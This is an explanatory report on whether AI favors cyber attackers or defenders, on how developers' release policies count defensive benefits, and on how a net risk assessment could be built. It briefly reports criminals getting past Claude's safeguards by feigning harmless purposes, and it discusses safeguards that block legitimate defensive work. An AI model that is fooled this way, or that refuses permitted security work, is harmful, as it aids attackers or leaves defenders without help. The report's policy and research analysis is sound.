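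British losses from impersonation, fake invoices and criminals posing as a company's chief executive fell to record lows in 2025. Cloned voices and faked video should help criminals most with these scams, so the fall is good evidence that better fakes don't automatically lead to higher losses. UK Finance credits bank investment and public education, but without a comparison group it can't show which of them worked.

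Central control works less well when a scam passes through several companies. Two thirds of authorized push payment frauds in the UK begin online and another 17% by phone or text, so the bank often sees only the final payment. Losses from purchase, investment and romance scams, which often start on other companies' platforms, reached record highs in the same year. British banks have to reimburse many of these victims but the platforms where the scams began don't, so the platforms have less reason to pay for better detection. UK Finance, whose members would save money if the government changed that, wants it to do so.

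## Could equal help from AI still favor one side?

Yes. Even if AI improved attackers' and defenders' work by the same amount, successful attacks could become more or less common, because the two sides need different things to win. Attackers often need only one success and can accept many failures. Defenders can start work before the attackers do and can remove a flaw for everyone at once. An assessor therefore can't find the net effect simply by subtracting one side's uplift from the other's.

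Whether equal help favors one side also depends on what "offense-defense balance" means. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the term can refer to what each side spends, how much damage attacks do, or how difficult they are. A company that doubles its security budget and suffers half as many break-ins has lost ground on spending but gained on damage.

### Why attackers might gain more

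Suppose an organization has 20 weak points, such as old servers and staff passwords, and each has a 95% chance of holding against an attacker. The chance that all 20 hold is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so an attacker who tries them all gets in 64% of the time. If AI halved the failure rate at every point, the attacker would still get in 40% of the time. To keep the attacker out 90% of the time, the defender would have to cut the failure rate at each point from 5% to about 0.5%.

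This calculation makes two assumptions that favor the attacker. It treats the weak points as independent, although one good password rule may protect several of them. It also assumes that an attack succeeds once the intruder gets in. Suppose the intruder then needs five more steps to reach anything valuable, with an 80% chance of going unnoticed at each, and the defender can stop the attack by noticing any one of them. The chance of completing all five is about 33%, so the chance of a successful attack falls from 64% to 21%.

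Cost may also favor attackers. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) notes that the strongest AI now needs a lot of computing for each task. If a thorough search for security flaws cost $1,000 per program, a company with 500 programs would pay $500,000 to search them all, while an attacker could pay $1,000 to search one. The gap is smaller for shared software, since one search of a widely used program can protect everyone who runs it.

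Attackers can also put up with less reliable tools. If a tool works 90% of the time and causes damage the other 10%, a criminal who uses it on 1,000 companies breaks into 900 and doesn't care about the rest, while a company that uses it to make 1,000 changes to its own systems has 100 outages. Withers expects reliability problems to help attackers most when they don't mind collateral damage. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which he describes as first aimed at Ukrainian businesses, spread around the world and did more than $10 billion in damage.

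Defenders also have to test, approve and install each fix, and the published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, a study for Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that a freely available model could exploit flaws after a software maker had published the fixes but before users received them. They make no claim about the overall balance between attackers and defenders. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reports that Google has discovered an AI tool designed to turn fixes into exploits.

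Even a rumor about a flaw may be enough for AI agents to find it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents found a flaw before the patch was public, when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. That is one person's account, but finding flaws this way threatens the common open-source practice of telling a small group about a flaw and keeping it secret until a fix is ready.

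Many organizations install fixes slowly even when nothing technical stops them. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. They argue that such businesses have been safe mainly because attacking them took skilled people and wasn't worth the trouble. Suppose an attack costs $500 in labor and brings in $200 on average. If AI cuts the cost to $50, the attack becomes profitable even though the victim's defenses are no worse than before.

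The National Academies consultation predicts that AI will favor attackers in the near term. Experts surveyed for *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Potter, Guo and colleagues, 2025) expected the same, but thought the gap would narrow. Potter and colleagues also reviewed the literature and found that AI was already common in attacks but little used in defense, especially for repairing flaws and installing the repairs. Their study is from April 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI began large programs to find and patch flaws, so the finding about repair is probably out of date, though the finding about installation may not be.

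### Why defenders might gain more

Defenders can search their own code for flaws before anyone else sees it. Murphy and Stone describe how Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that human reviewers missed. The flaw was fixed before the faulty version was released, so no users had to install a patch. Attackers can't get ahead of a company that does this well unless they steal the code.

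Owners can also see inside their own networks, while an intruder has to explore them. According to the National Academies consultation, defensive AI becomes more useful as it sees more of the network. An organization gets little from this advantage if it doesn't know which machines it has.

Another advantage is that defenders can use the best models openly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates how far the best freely downloadable model trails the best closed ones. The AI Security Institute describes this kind of gap as preparation time for defenders. Six or seven months is enough to write most patches, but not always to deliver them, as the slow spread of Linux fixes to Android phones showed.

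The head start is also smaller than it looks, because criminals use closed models too. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, describes two groups that got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude by pretending to have a harmless purpose. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that a head start helps less once a field nears the limit of what better models can add. For example, a newer model doesn't help find flaws in a program if an older one can already find them all.

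Finally, a defender can remove a flaw for everyone. When a browser's maker fixes a flaw and the browser updates itself, every attacker who relied on that flaw loses it. The benefit is much smaller for software that each owner has to update by hand.

### Detection and deception

Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict at Georgia Tech, argues more broadly that AI favors defenders. AI is good at finding patterns in large amounts of data, which helps defenders detect attacks, but bad at the original deception that attackers need. In his view, AI therefore lets attackers do more with less without making them much better at reaching a chosen target unnoticed. He expects the defenders' advantage to be greatest in large organizations, which have the most data to analyze.

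He supports this with real attacks. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 targets. Anthropic said the AI did 80–90% of the work but that only a few of the attacks succeeded. The group relied mostly on well-known tools that a good security team could detect. In a later case, hackers used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. A month earlier, a group working without AI had taken more than 15 times as much from the same government.

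These cases are weaker evidence than he suggests. A low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can easily try 30 targets and needs only a few successes. The amount of data stolen also depends on which systems the hackers reached, so it is a poor measure of how good their methods were.

His claim that AI can't do original offensive work has also held up poorly since April 2026, because GPT-6.2 Astra built or repaired its own tools while breaking into Zero Energy. The poor results in Simbian's benchmark also cast doubt on the idea that AI excels at detection, though that test used older models. He could still be right about deception, because nobody has published a test of these attacking agents against a full security team.

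Maschmeyer agrees with Murphy and Stone that small, poorly defended organizations will be worse off. His prediction also depends on faster patching. They therefore disagree mostly about well-defended organizations.

### Why the advantage could change sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, explain how the same increase in effort on both sides could help attackers at first and defenders later. Their argument for software flaws goes like this:

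1. A program has a limited number of flaws, and both sides search for them.
2. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender hasn't found, because the defender patches the rest.
3. When neither side has searched much, they mostly find different flaws, so nearly everything the attacker finds is useful.
4. As both search more, the defender has already patched a growing share of what the attacker finds.
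5. Once the defender has found every flaw, the attacker has nothing left to use.

Let N be the number of flaws, and let A and D be the number that the attacker and the defender each find. If A and D are no larger than N and each side's finds are random, the expected number that only the attacker has is:

A × (N − D) ÷ N

With 10 flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has | If the attacker finds one more | If the defender finds one more |
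|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | +0.2 | −0.8 |

If AI doubles the number of flaws each side finds from 2 to 4, the attacker's usable flaws rise from 1.6 to 2.4. If it doubles the number from 5 to 10, they fall from 2.5 to zero. The table also shows why it is usually wrong to give defensive uplift equal credit. One more find is worth four times as much to the attacker as to the defender when each side has found two flaws, but the reverse is true when each has found eight.

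The number of flaws an attack needs also matters. If one is enough, the attacker in this example is about 98% likely to have at least one that the defender has missed when both sides have found eight, and 90% likely when both have found nine. The defender then gains the advantage only when almost every flaw is gone. In practice, some flaws are useless to an attacker and some attacks need several, so the truth is probably between this case and one where only the number of flaws the attacker has matters.

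Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar AI models, they may find more of the same flaws, which helps the defender. In the middle row of the table, the defender has already found half of the attacker's five flaws by chance alone. If the defender had found four of them, the attacker would have one usable flaw instead of 2.5. Estimates of this overlap from before AI were mostly low, and there is little newer data.

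The model also assumes nobody adds new flaws. Suppose that each month programmers add four flaws and defenders then fix half of all the flaws in the program. The number left after each month's fixes settles at four. If AI lets defenders fix 90%, that number falls to about 0.4. But if programmers also use AI to write three times as much code, and so add 12 flaws a month, it settles at about 1.3. Murphy and Stone cite a similar worry from Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to create more products to defend, and more complex ones, though he thinks it may also help people design safer software.

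No one knows where any given program sits on this curve, but some are clearly nearer the end than others. Ozment and Schechter's estimate puts OpenBSD's old code well along it, whereas agents in OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel found hundreds of flaws in a small part of the code. The agents chose which code to examine, so the rest may have fewer, but Linux defenders don't seem close to running out of flaws to find.

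Some kinds of defense may never reach the point where the advantage changes sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe use missiles as an example. If a ship fires one interceptor at each missile and 80% of the interceptors hit, two out of 10 missiles get through, and 20 out of 100. More effort on both sides keeps helping the attacker unless the defender can fill the sky with interceptors. Phishing looks more like missiles than like software flaws, because criminals can't run out of emails to send. If a filter stops 97% of phishing emails and AI lets criminals send 10 times as many, 10 times as many get through.

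### Software and biology

The arguments above rest on premises that hold in software but may not in biology.

| Question | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Can defenders find every threat? | Perhaps, in one version of one program | No, because there are too many possible pathogens |
| Does finding a threat nearly remove it? | Yes, if a patch is quick to write | No, because a treatment or vaccine takes much longer |
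| Can defenders copy the protection cheaply? | Yes, although owners may have to install it | No, because someone has to make and deliver each dose |
| Must the defense hold everywhere? | Often, within one organization | Not always, because an outbreak can die out |
| Can attackers retry cheaply? | Yes | Less easily, because they need materials and laboratory skill |

The first three rows favor attackers in biology. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that cures for engineered pathogens would lag behind the pathogens themselves. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* adds that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. If so, access to better models would help defenders much less in biology than in software. Neither paper measures this, but it is plausible because vaccines take a long time to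 reach people after they are designed.

The last two rows are better for defenders. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once protection prevents more than two thirds of those infections. Unlike the organization with 20 weak points, health officials can therefore fail to protect many individuals and still stop the outbreak. This advantage doesn't apply to toxins, which don't spread from person to person.

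Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work. Their argument that more effort eventually favors defenders shouldn't be applied to biology without a model specific to biology.

### What the evidence can already test

Researchers have tested some of these claims much better than others.

| Claim | What would support attackers | What would support defenders | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
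| Attackers exploit fixes before users install them | More attacks between a fix's publication and its installation | Users install fixes faster than attackers can use them | Experiments show it is possible, but not how often criminals do it |
| Defenders can use up the flaws | Repeated searches keep finding many new flaws | Repeated searches of unchanged code find fewer | Slow decline in OpenBSD's old code, but no sign of it across the industry |
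| Attack is easier than defense with the same model | Attackers win more often under fair rules | Defenders win more often under fair rules | No significant difference in 23 contests |
| AI intruders are easy to detect | They get past staffed security teams | Security teams catch them more often than human intruders | No published test with the strongest models |
| Early access protects users | Attackers exploit as many flaws as before | Attackers exploit fewer flaws | Mosk's data are compatible with either |

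Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects the current rise in published flaws to take a long time to level off, but we can't tell from such counts alone whether flaws are running out.

A more direct test would be to run two independent searches of the same unchanged program. If one search found 50 flaws, the other found 40, and 20 flaws turned up in both, a standard estimate of the total would be 50 × 40 ÷ 20 = 100. Together the two searches would have found 70 of them. The estimate would be too low if both searches missed the same kinds of flaws, as two similar AI models probably would, so researchers would ideally use very different methods for each search.

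The claim about poorly defended organizations should be one of the easier ones to check. If Murphy and Stone are right, attacks on small businesses should rise faster than attacks on large ones as AI gets cheaper, even where small businesses' defenses haven't changed. Researchers would need attack records that include small businesses, which are less likely to notice a break-in or report it.

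## How do AI developers count defensive benefits when they release models?

AI developers mostly account for defensive benefits by deciding who may use a model. OpenAI rates a model's danger by what an attacker could do with it. Benefits to defenders can't lower that rating, but they can lead OpenAI to give approved defenders a less restricted version. Reflection, which publishes an open-weight model, lets defensive benefits count toward its danger rating but hasn't measured them.

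### What the written policies allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the "Critical" threshold described earlier. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity skills because, "in addition to helping protect vulnerable systems", they can create new risks. After that, the procedure is almost entirely about attackers. Testers try to estimate the most that an adversary could get out of a model, so they use the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses. An internal committee then judges whether the safeguards are good enough, based on four things:

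- how capable the model is in the area
- what severe harm it could lead to, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- how well the safeguards work
- how much risk other companies' models already pose

Help for defenders isn't on the list. If two models were equally good at attacking but one repaired twice as many flaws, both would get the same rating and need the same safeguards.

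The fourth item lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the rival. The item doesn't cover a model that strengthens defenders so much that the same attack skills do less damage.

OpenAI lists "Trust-based Access" as a safeguard against malicious users. It means giving a model only to people who won't use it to cause severe harm. A program for approved defenders therefore counts as a way to reduce risk, whether or not it improves anyone's defenses.

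A good reason to keep benefits out of the rating is that a company that could subtract them from dangers would be tempted to overestimate them, and there is no agreed way to check its figures. But the rating then can't reflect the harm of withholding a model that would have prevented attacks. OpenAI promised to revise the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but the changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security during training and deployment, so they probably won't alter how the framework treats benefits.

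Anthropic leaves more room for defensive benefits. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Since version 3.0, the policy has committed the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Each report assesses the overall risk from Anthropic's models and the marginal risk, which is what they add to existing risk. It also explains why Anthropic decided to continue developing and deploying them. An argument about benefits to defenders would fit in that explanation, where it could support a release without changing the risk estimate.

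Google DeepMind and Meta have discussed benefits in more general terms, without explaining how they would measure a benefit to defenders. When Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, it proposed weighing a model's overall benefits against its risks, a comparison that could affect its choice of safeguards. Meta's framework of February 2025 based its risk thresholds on whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, so a benefit to defenders could not change the rating. Meta did present benefits to society as the reason for building advanced AI.

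### Who gets the less restricted models

In 2026 the main developers began offering defenders models that the public could use only partly or not at all. *The Defender's Window*, a report by the consultancy LRQA, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI chose opposite approaches within two weeks of each other in April.

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations, including Project Glasswing's founding partners and others that maintain critical software, and did not take applications. It reasoned that other companies would match the model within months, so the head start should go to those who can patch the software that most of the internet runs on. It also promised participants free use of its models worth as much as $100 million, and said it would donate $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software.

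OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February and expanded it to thousands of defenders in April. Individuals verify their identity online, companies apply through a representative, and the top tier is by invitation. OpenAI argued that serving only elite organizations would leave hospitals, city governments and smaller security firms with worse tools than large companies have.

By November there were several such arrangements:

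| Arrangement | Who can use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Selected organizations | Mythos models |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Security professionals whom Anthropic has vetted | Fewer blocks on legitimate security work |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Approved organizations | The same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards |
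| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Approved defenders | Help with reviewing code, analyzing malware and investigating incidents |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Approved security specialists | Help with simulated attacks, and GPT-6 Cyber for a select group at first |
| Fairwind Program (Google) | Vetted defenders | Gemini 4 Argon without its cybersecurity restrictions |

The details of the last three come from Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

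The two Claude 5.2 models, for example, are the same model underneath, so a test of raw ability would give the same result for both. Anthropic expresses its view of the benefits to defenders through the safeguards it removes and the organizations it approves.

OpenAI drew a similar line within GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version reviews code and writes patches but refuses to write exploits that prove a flaw is real. This line is sensible because patches help defenders more than attackers. But maintainers also need working exploits to tell real reports from false ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to protect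 themselves.

GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra specialized for security work, is the clearest evidence that a model's rating is separate from who can access it. OpenAI released it in November only to approved customers, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI still rated it Critical. This fits the framework, because the rating describes what the model could do if misused.

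### A rating that counts defenders without testing them

Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model, in late 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam's cyber risk "Limited", which it defines as "no material shift in the offense-defense balance" because of the model, and no significant growth in threats beyond what similar open-weight models already make possible. A "Critical" rating would require the model to contribute decisively to a severe attack, or to a broad erosion of defenses, in a way that no released open model, or frontier model without robust safeguards, could have.

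The company tested Beam on 50 capture-the-flag challenges supplied by Irregular, the security firm that also tested GPT-6 Astra. Forty tested single attack skills, and ten were long attacks with many steps. Beam worked alone, with up to 1,000 commands per challenge.

Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. Among the models tested, it solved the second-highest number of the 14 hard challenges, but it failed the only expert one. The two strongest models solved 31 of the 50 challenges, and the others solved between 6 and 30. Beam outperformed every Western open-weight model but not the leading open-weight models, which are Chinese. Reflection concluded that Beam was in line with comparable models.

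This is reasonable evidence that Beam adds little to what attackers can already download, although Reflection acknowledges that agent software tuned for hacking might raise the score. It doesn't show whether the release helps attackers or defenders more, because none of the 50 challenges required the model to repair a flaw, detect an intruder or clean up after an attack. If Beam attacks about as well as its rivals, its release shifts the balance toward defenders if it patches much better, but could shift it toward attackers if it patches much worse and defenders use it in place of better tools.

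To make Beam safer, Reflection removed exploit collections, malware source code and descriptions of attackers' methods from the model's training data. This may have made Beam less useful to malware analysts, which Reflection could check by testing it on malware analysis.

Reflection also based the rating on "broader societal factors", including "the benefit that open release brings to defenders". It argues generally that open weights let researchers inspect a model, find its weaknesses and make it safer, and spread the benefits of advanced AI to more people. That is plausible, and a hospital could also run such a model on its own machines without sending confidential logs to an outside company. But the report gives no estimate of this benefit, so we can't tell how much it influenced the rating. Relying on an unmeasured benefit is also riskier here than in an access program, because Reflection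 can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

Comparing a new model with other open-weight models is also a problem because, as those models get better at hacking, the new one can be more capable too and still be judged to cause "no material shift," even if defenders have not kept up.

### What developers measure when they announce a model

In *Path to Astra* (2026), the post announcing the Critical rating, OpenAI describes helping defenders find and fix flaws as "a central pillar of our safety approach." The cybersecurity results in the post, however, are about attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests exploits against Chrome's V8 engine. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra discovered and used two zero-days while taking it. Experts also had it build working attacks on a hardened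 browser and a hardened operating system.

Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate defensive work, but gave no figure for how often.

An earlier post, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, mentions "meaningful benefits for cyberdefense" alongside new risks. To illustrate the progress behind both, it cites scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. The example is reasonable because both attackers and defenders can use the skills these challenges test, but it doesn't show that anyone's defenses improved.

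The results reported for GPT-6 Cyber come closer to a defensive benefit. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and Bot Mutiny reports that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports. Those fixes benefit Firefox users. To measure the model's uplift, however, we would need to know how many flaws Mozilla's own staff or an older model would have found in the same time.

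OpenAI did provide a baseline for its run on the Linux kernel, but it was an older model rather than defenders working without AI. GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research setup. This comparison tests attack, as does *ExploitGym*, on which GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%.

Much of the public evidence on defense that includes a proper comparison comes from elsewhere, such as Microsoft's phishing trial and Mosk's study of Glasswing. Developers can run defensive tests, since Microsoft tested its own product with a control group.

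### Are the benefits a good enough reason?

Supporters of giving defenders strong models argue that withholding them favors attackers, because criminals can use open-weight models or trick their way past the safeguards of closed ones, while a law-abiding hospital has to accept a refusal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says such models should help defenders find and address flaws before attackers do. LRQA describes a case where this happened in 2025. Google had intelligence that attackers were preparing to exploit a flaw in SQLite, but it didn't know which one. Its AI agent, Big Sleep, found the flaw, and SQLite's developers patched it before the attackers struck.

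That is one success by a company using its own tool, so it doesn't show how often access programs prevent attacks. But it is better evidence than a count of flaws found, because there was good reason to believe attackers were about to use this flaw.

Safeguards also make models less helpful to legitimate users, an effect Reflection measured better than most developers. Beam complied with 87.7% of clearly harmless requests, but only 70.8% of those that were permissible but sensitive. Questions from defenders often fall into the second group. In one stage of safety training, the model became about 8% better at refusing harmful requests and about 10% worse at answering harmless ones, and the next stage reversed most of both changes. These figures combine 15 kinds of harm, including hacking, so the rate for cybersecurity questions could be higher or lower.

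Critics reply that companies assert defensive benefits without demonstrating them. That criticism is now too harsh when it comes to finding flaws, because Mosk measured a rise in disclosures at Glasswing's partners. But he couldn't show that attackers exploited fewer flaws, so it still holds for protecting users.

Another complaint is that the benefits go to a few chosen firms. LRQA, like Murphy and Stone, argues that AI makes smaller organizations worth attacking, yet these were the least likely to get Mythos Preview. Anthropic answers that a fix in widely used software protects everyone who runs it. That is true of a flaw in Windows if a hospital installs the update, but the fix doesn't help with a server the hospital has misconfigured. A broad program like OpenAI's could help with that.

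Broader access makes screening harder, though. Checking 50 organizations is much easier than checking thousands of people, any of whom might lie about their purpose or have their account stolen. Supporters of narrow access can fairly say that OpenAI's approach would help more defenders but also expose the model to more potential attackers. Neither company has published enough about misuse by approved users to compare the two approaches.

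LRQA also doubts that restricted models matter as much as the publicity suggests, and cites independent work that used public models to reproduce much of what Mythos Preview could do. If that is right, access mattered less both to the firms that got it and to the smaller organizations that didn't. The earlier evidence supports this more for finding flaws than for exploiting them. In Lee and Brumley's tests, public models could trigger crashes but were far behind Mythos Preview at gaining full control. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore probably withheld more from attackers than from defenders, who can often repair a flaw from the crash alone.

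Developers can also have a financial interest in the defensive uses of their models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream and a top priority for its new chief revenue officer. GPT-6 Cyber was its fourth cybersecurity model of the year. Shao cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion. A company in that market gains when people believe that attackers are becoming more dangerous, and also when they believe that its model is the remedy.

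The commercial motive doesn't make either belief false. Anthropic gave up immediate sales by keeping Mythos Preview off the open market, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. Paying customers are also some evidence that a product is useful, although security buyers often can't tell whether a tool prevented an attack or nobody tried one. The motive is still a good reason for outsiders to run the defensive tests, because the companies that profit from the benefits currently choose which ones to report.

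## How would a net assessment be designed?

No published assessment seems to follow one threat from tests of attackers and defenders through to an estimate of the remaining harm. Most of the parts exist, though, and an independent assessor could combine them.

### Choosing the threat and the baseline

The threat has to be narrow enough to measure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to choose one by listing who attacks, whom they attack and how. The attackers come from a RAND scale that runs from amateur hackers to the top operations of the most capable states. The lists produce 560 combinations, and the researchers drop the implausible or historically rare ones. They also favor threats where they expect AI to help attackers most. A net assessor shouldn't copy that last rule, because it would leave out threats where AI mainly helps defenders and so bias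 the result.

A net assessment could cover ransomware gangs that break into small companies through flaws in internet-facing software, over one year. The period matters because a defense that takes eight months to install provides no protection during a six-month assessment but a lot over three years. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected harm from a system's behavior over a set period, so the estimate depends on the conditions of use as well as on the model.

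A net assessment needs to measure attackers and defenders against the same baseline. Risk modelers often start from a world without AI, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, expect data on attacks without AI to become harder to get. An assessor could instead use the tools both sides had on a fixed date, such as January 2026, and keep that baseline for later models so that small increases from one model to the next are still counted. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says assessors should also state increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

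### Testing both sides with the same model

In a matched test, attackers and defenders work on the same systems, with the same flaws, time limit and budget. Each side does the work both with and without the model, which gives four conditions. In an invented result, the share of attacks that succeed is:

| | Defenders without the model | Defenders with the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers without the model** | 10% | 6% |
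| **Attackers with the model** | 15% | 9% |

A study of attackers alone would measure only the 10% and 15% success rates, and a study of defenders alone would measure only the 10% and 6%. Neither would measure the 9%, which matters most once both sides have the model. In this example, the defense cuts success by 40% whether or not attackers have the model. If attackers learned to use the model to get around the defense, the 9% might rise to 13%, which is only about 13% lower than the 15% they would achieve without the defense.

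Testers would need about 460 attacks in each condition for a good chance of telling a 15% attack success rate from a 9% one. Running that many is feasible when AI agents do the work alone, but hardly possible with human teams.

*Cybersecurity AI*, a study of 23 matches between identical AI teams, offers the clearest proposal for paired testing. It recommends counting a defense as successful only if the service stays up, and recording how long each side takes as well as whether it succeeds. A 15-minute test that records only success can't distinguish an attack that would have worked in the sixteenth minute from one that would never have worked.

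*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers some of what a net assessment needs, namely AI attacks in 32 simulated environments and automated ways to strengthen systems. Running the attacks and the strengthening methods on the same environments would fill in much of the table.

Potter and colleagues have already assessed both sides with the same method, splitting attacks and defenses into steps and grading AI's effect on each step from "no demonstrated effect" to large-scale real-world use. Their grades show where people use AI but not how much harm it causes or prevents, because a widely used tool may help very little.

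### From success rates to expected harm

Test results for the two sides become comparable once the assessor converts them into the same unit. A common formula is:

expected harm = attempts × success rate × loss per successful attack

Suppose that before the model existed, ransomware gangs made 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeeded, and each success cost the victim $1 million. AI then raises attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 15%, and some companies adopt a defense that cuts the success rate by 40%.

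| Situation | Attempts | Average success rate | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 1,000 | 10% | $100 million |
| Attackers use the model | 1,500 | 15% | $225 million |
| 60% of companies also use the defense | 1,500 | 11.4% | $171 million |
| All companies use the defense | 1,500 | 9% | $135 million |

A defense that cuts attack success by 40% at 60% of companies cuts it by 24% on average (0.4 × 0.6). Harm therefore still rises by $71 million, from $100 million to $171 million. Returning to $100 million would take a cut of about 56% at every company (1 − 100 ÷ 225). If only 60% of companies used the defense, it would have to stop about 93% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed against them, because the other 40% would still lose $90 million.

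This example assumes that every attacker can use the model, that the defense works from the first day, and that attackers don't avoid companies that have it. An assessor would have to correct for all three.

**Access.** Suppose the developer's safeguards keep the model from the attackers who made half of the original attempts. Without any new defense, this would cut expected harm from $225 million to $162.5 million. That $62.5 million reduction is larger than the $54 million that the defense prevents at 60% of companies. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, leave access out of their estimates because determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards. They suggest adding it as another number to multiply by, and expect it to matter more as safeguards improve.

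If the defense reaches companies three months into the year, it prevents a quarter less harm, and total harm is $184.5 million instead of $171 million. The delay should include the time needed to confirm, release and install a repair.

**Adoption.** The 60% adoption rate should be based on what similar companies have installed. In theory, more investment eventually favors defenders, but Murphy and Stone point out that this matters in practice only if companies invest. Attackers may also notice which companies have adopted the defense. If half of the attempts on protected companies moved to unprotected ones, harm would be $198 million.

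### Which input matters most?

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a 10% error in attempts, success rate or loss changes the result by 10%. A 10% error in the strength of the defense or the share of companies using it changes the result by only about 3%. But an assessor will know some inputs much better than others. The next table shows the $171 million case with one input changed at a time, using invented ranges.

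| Input | Range | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per successful attack | $0.5 million to $3 million | $86 million to $513 million |
| Attempts | 1,200 to 2,500 | $137 million to $285 million |
| Success rate without the defense | 12% to 20% | $137 million to $228 million |
| Cut in success from the defense | 60% to 20% | $144 million to $198 million |
| Share of companies using the defense | 90% to 30% | $144 million to $198 million |

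Loss per attack matters most for the total. But unless AI changes the loss per attack, that figure doesn't affect whether AI has made things worse, because a different figure would change losses with and without AI by the same proportion. For that question, the number of attempts matters most in this example, and no laboratory test can show how many gangs will decide to attack. Experts also find attempts hard to estimate. In Murray and colleagues' study, they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they do, than about an attack's chance of success.

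### What existing methods could contribute

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, propose a method for Google DeepMind that measures what attacks cost the attacker:

1. They choose a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to measure inflation. Theirs has seven, and they drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.
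2. They use incident records and expert estimates to find the bottlenecks, the stages that are hard or expensive enough to hold attackers back.
3. They test whether a model makes those stages cheaper than they are for people working without it.
4. They combine the results into a "cost differential score", which is higher when the model could save attackers more.

The published results cover Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges and is long out of date. The method could still be useful for a net assessment, because Rodriguez and colleagues also propose scoring defenses by the costs they impose on attackers who use AI. For example, if a working exploit costs an attacker $10,000 without AI and $1,000 with it, a defense that raises the cost to $4,000 restores a third of the cost that AI removed.

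To turn that into expected harm, an assessor would need to know how many gangs would attack at $1,000 but not at $4,000. The score would also leave out defenses that don't make an attack more expensive, such as good backups, which reduce the loss from a successful attack.

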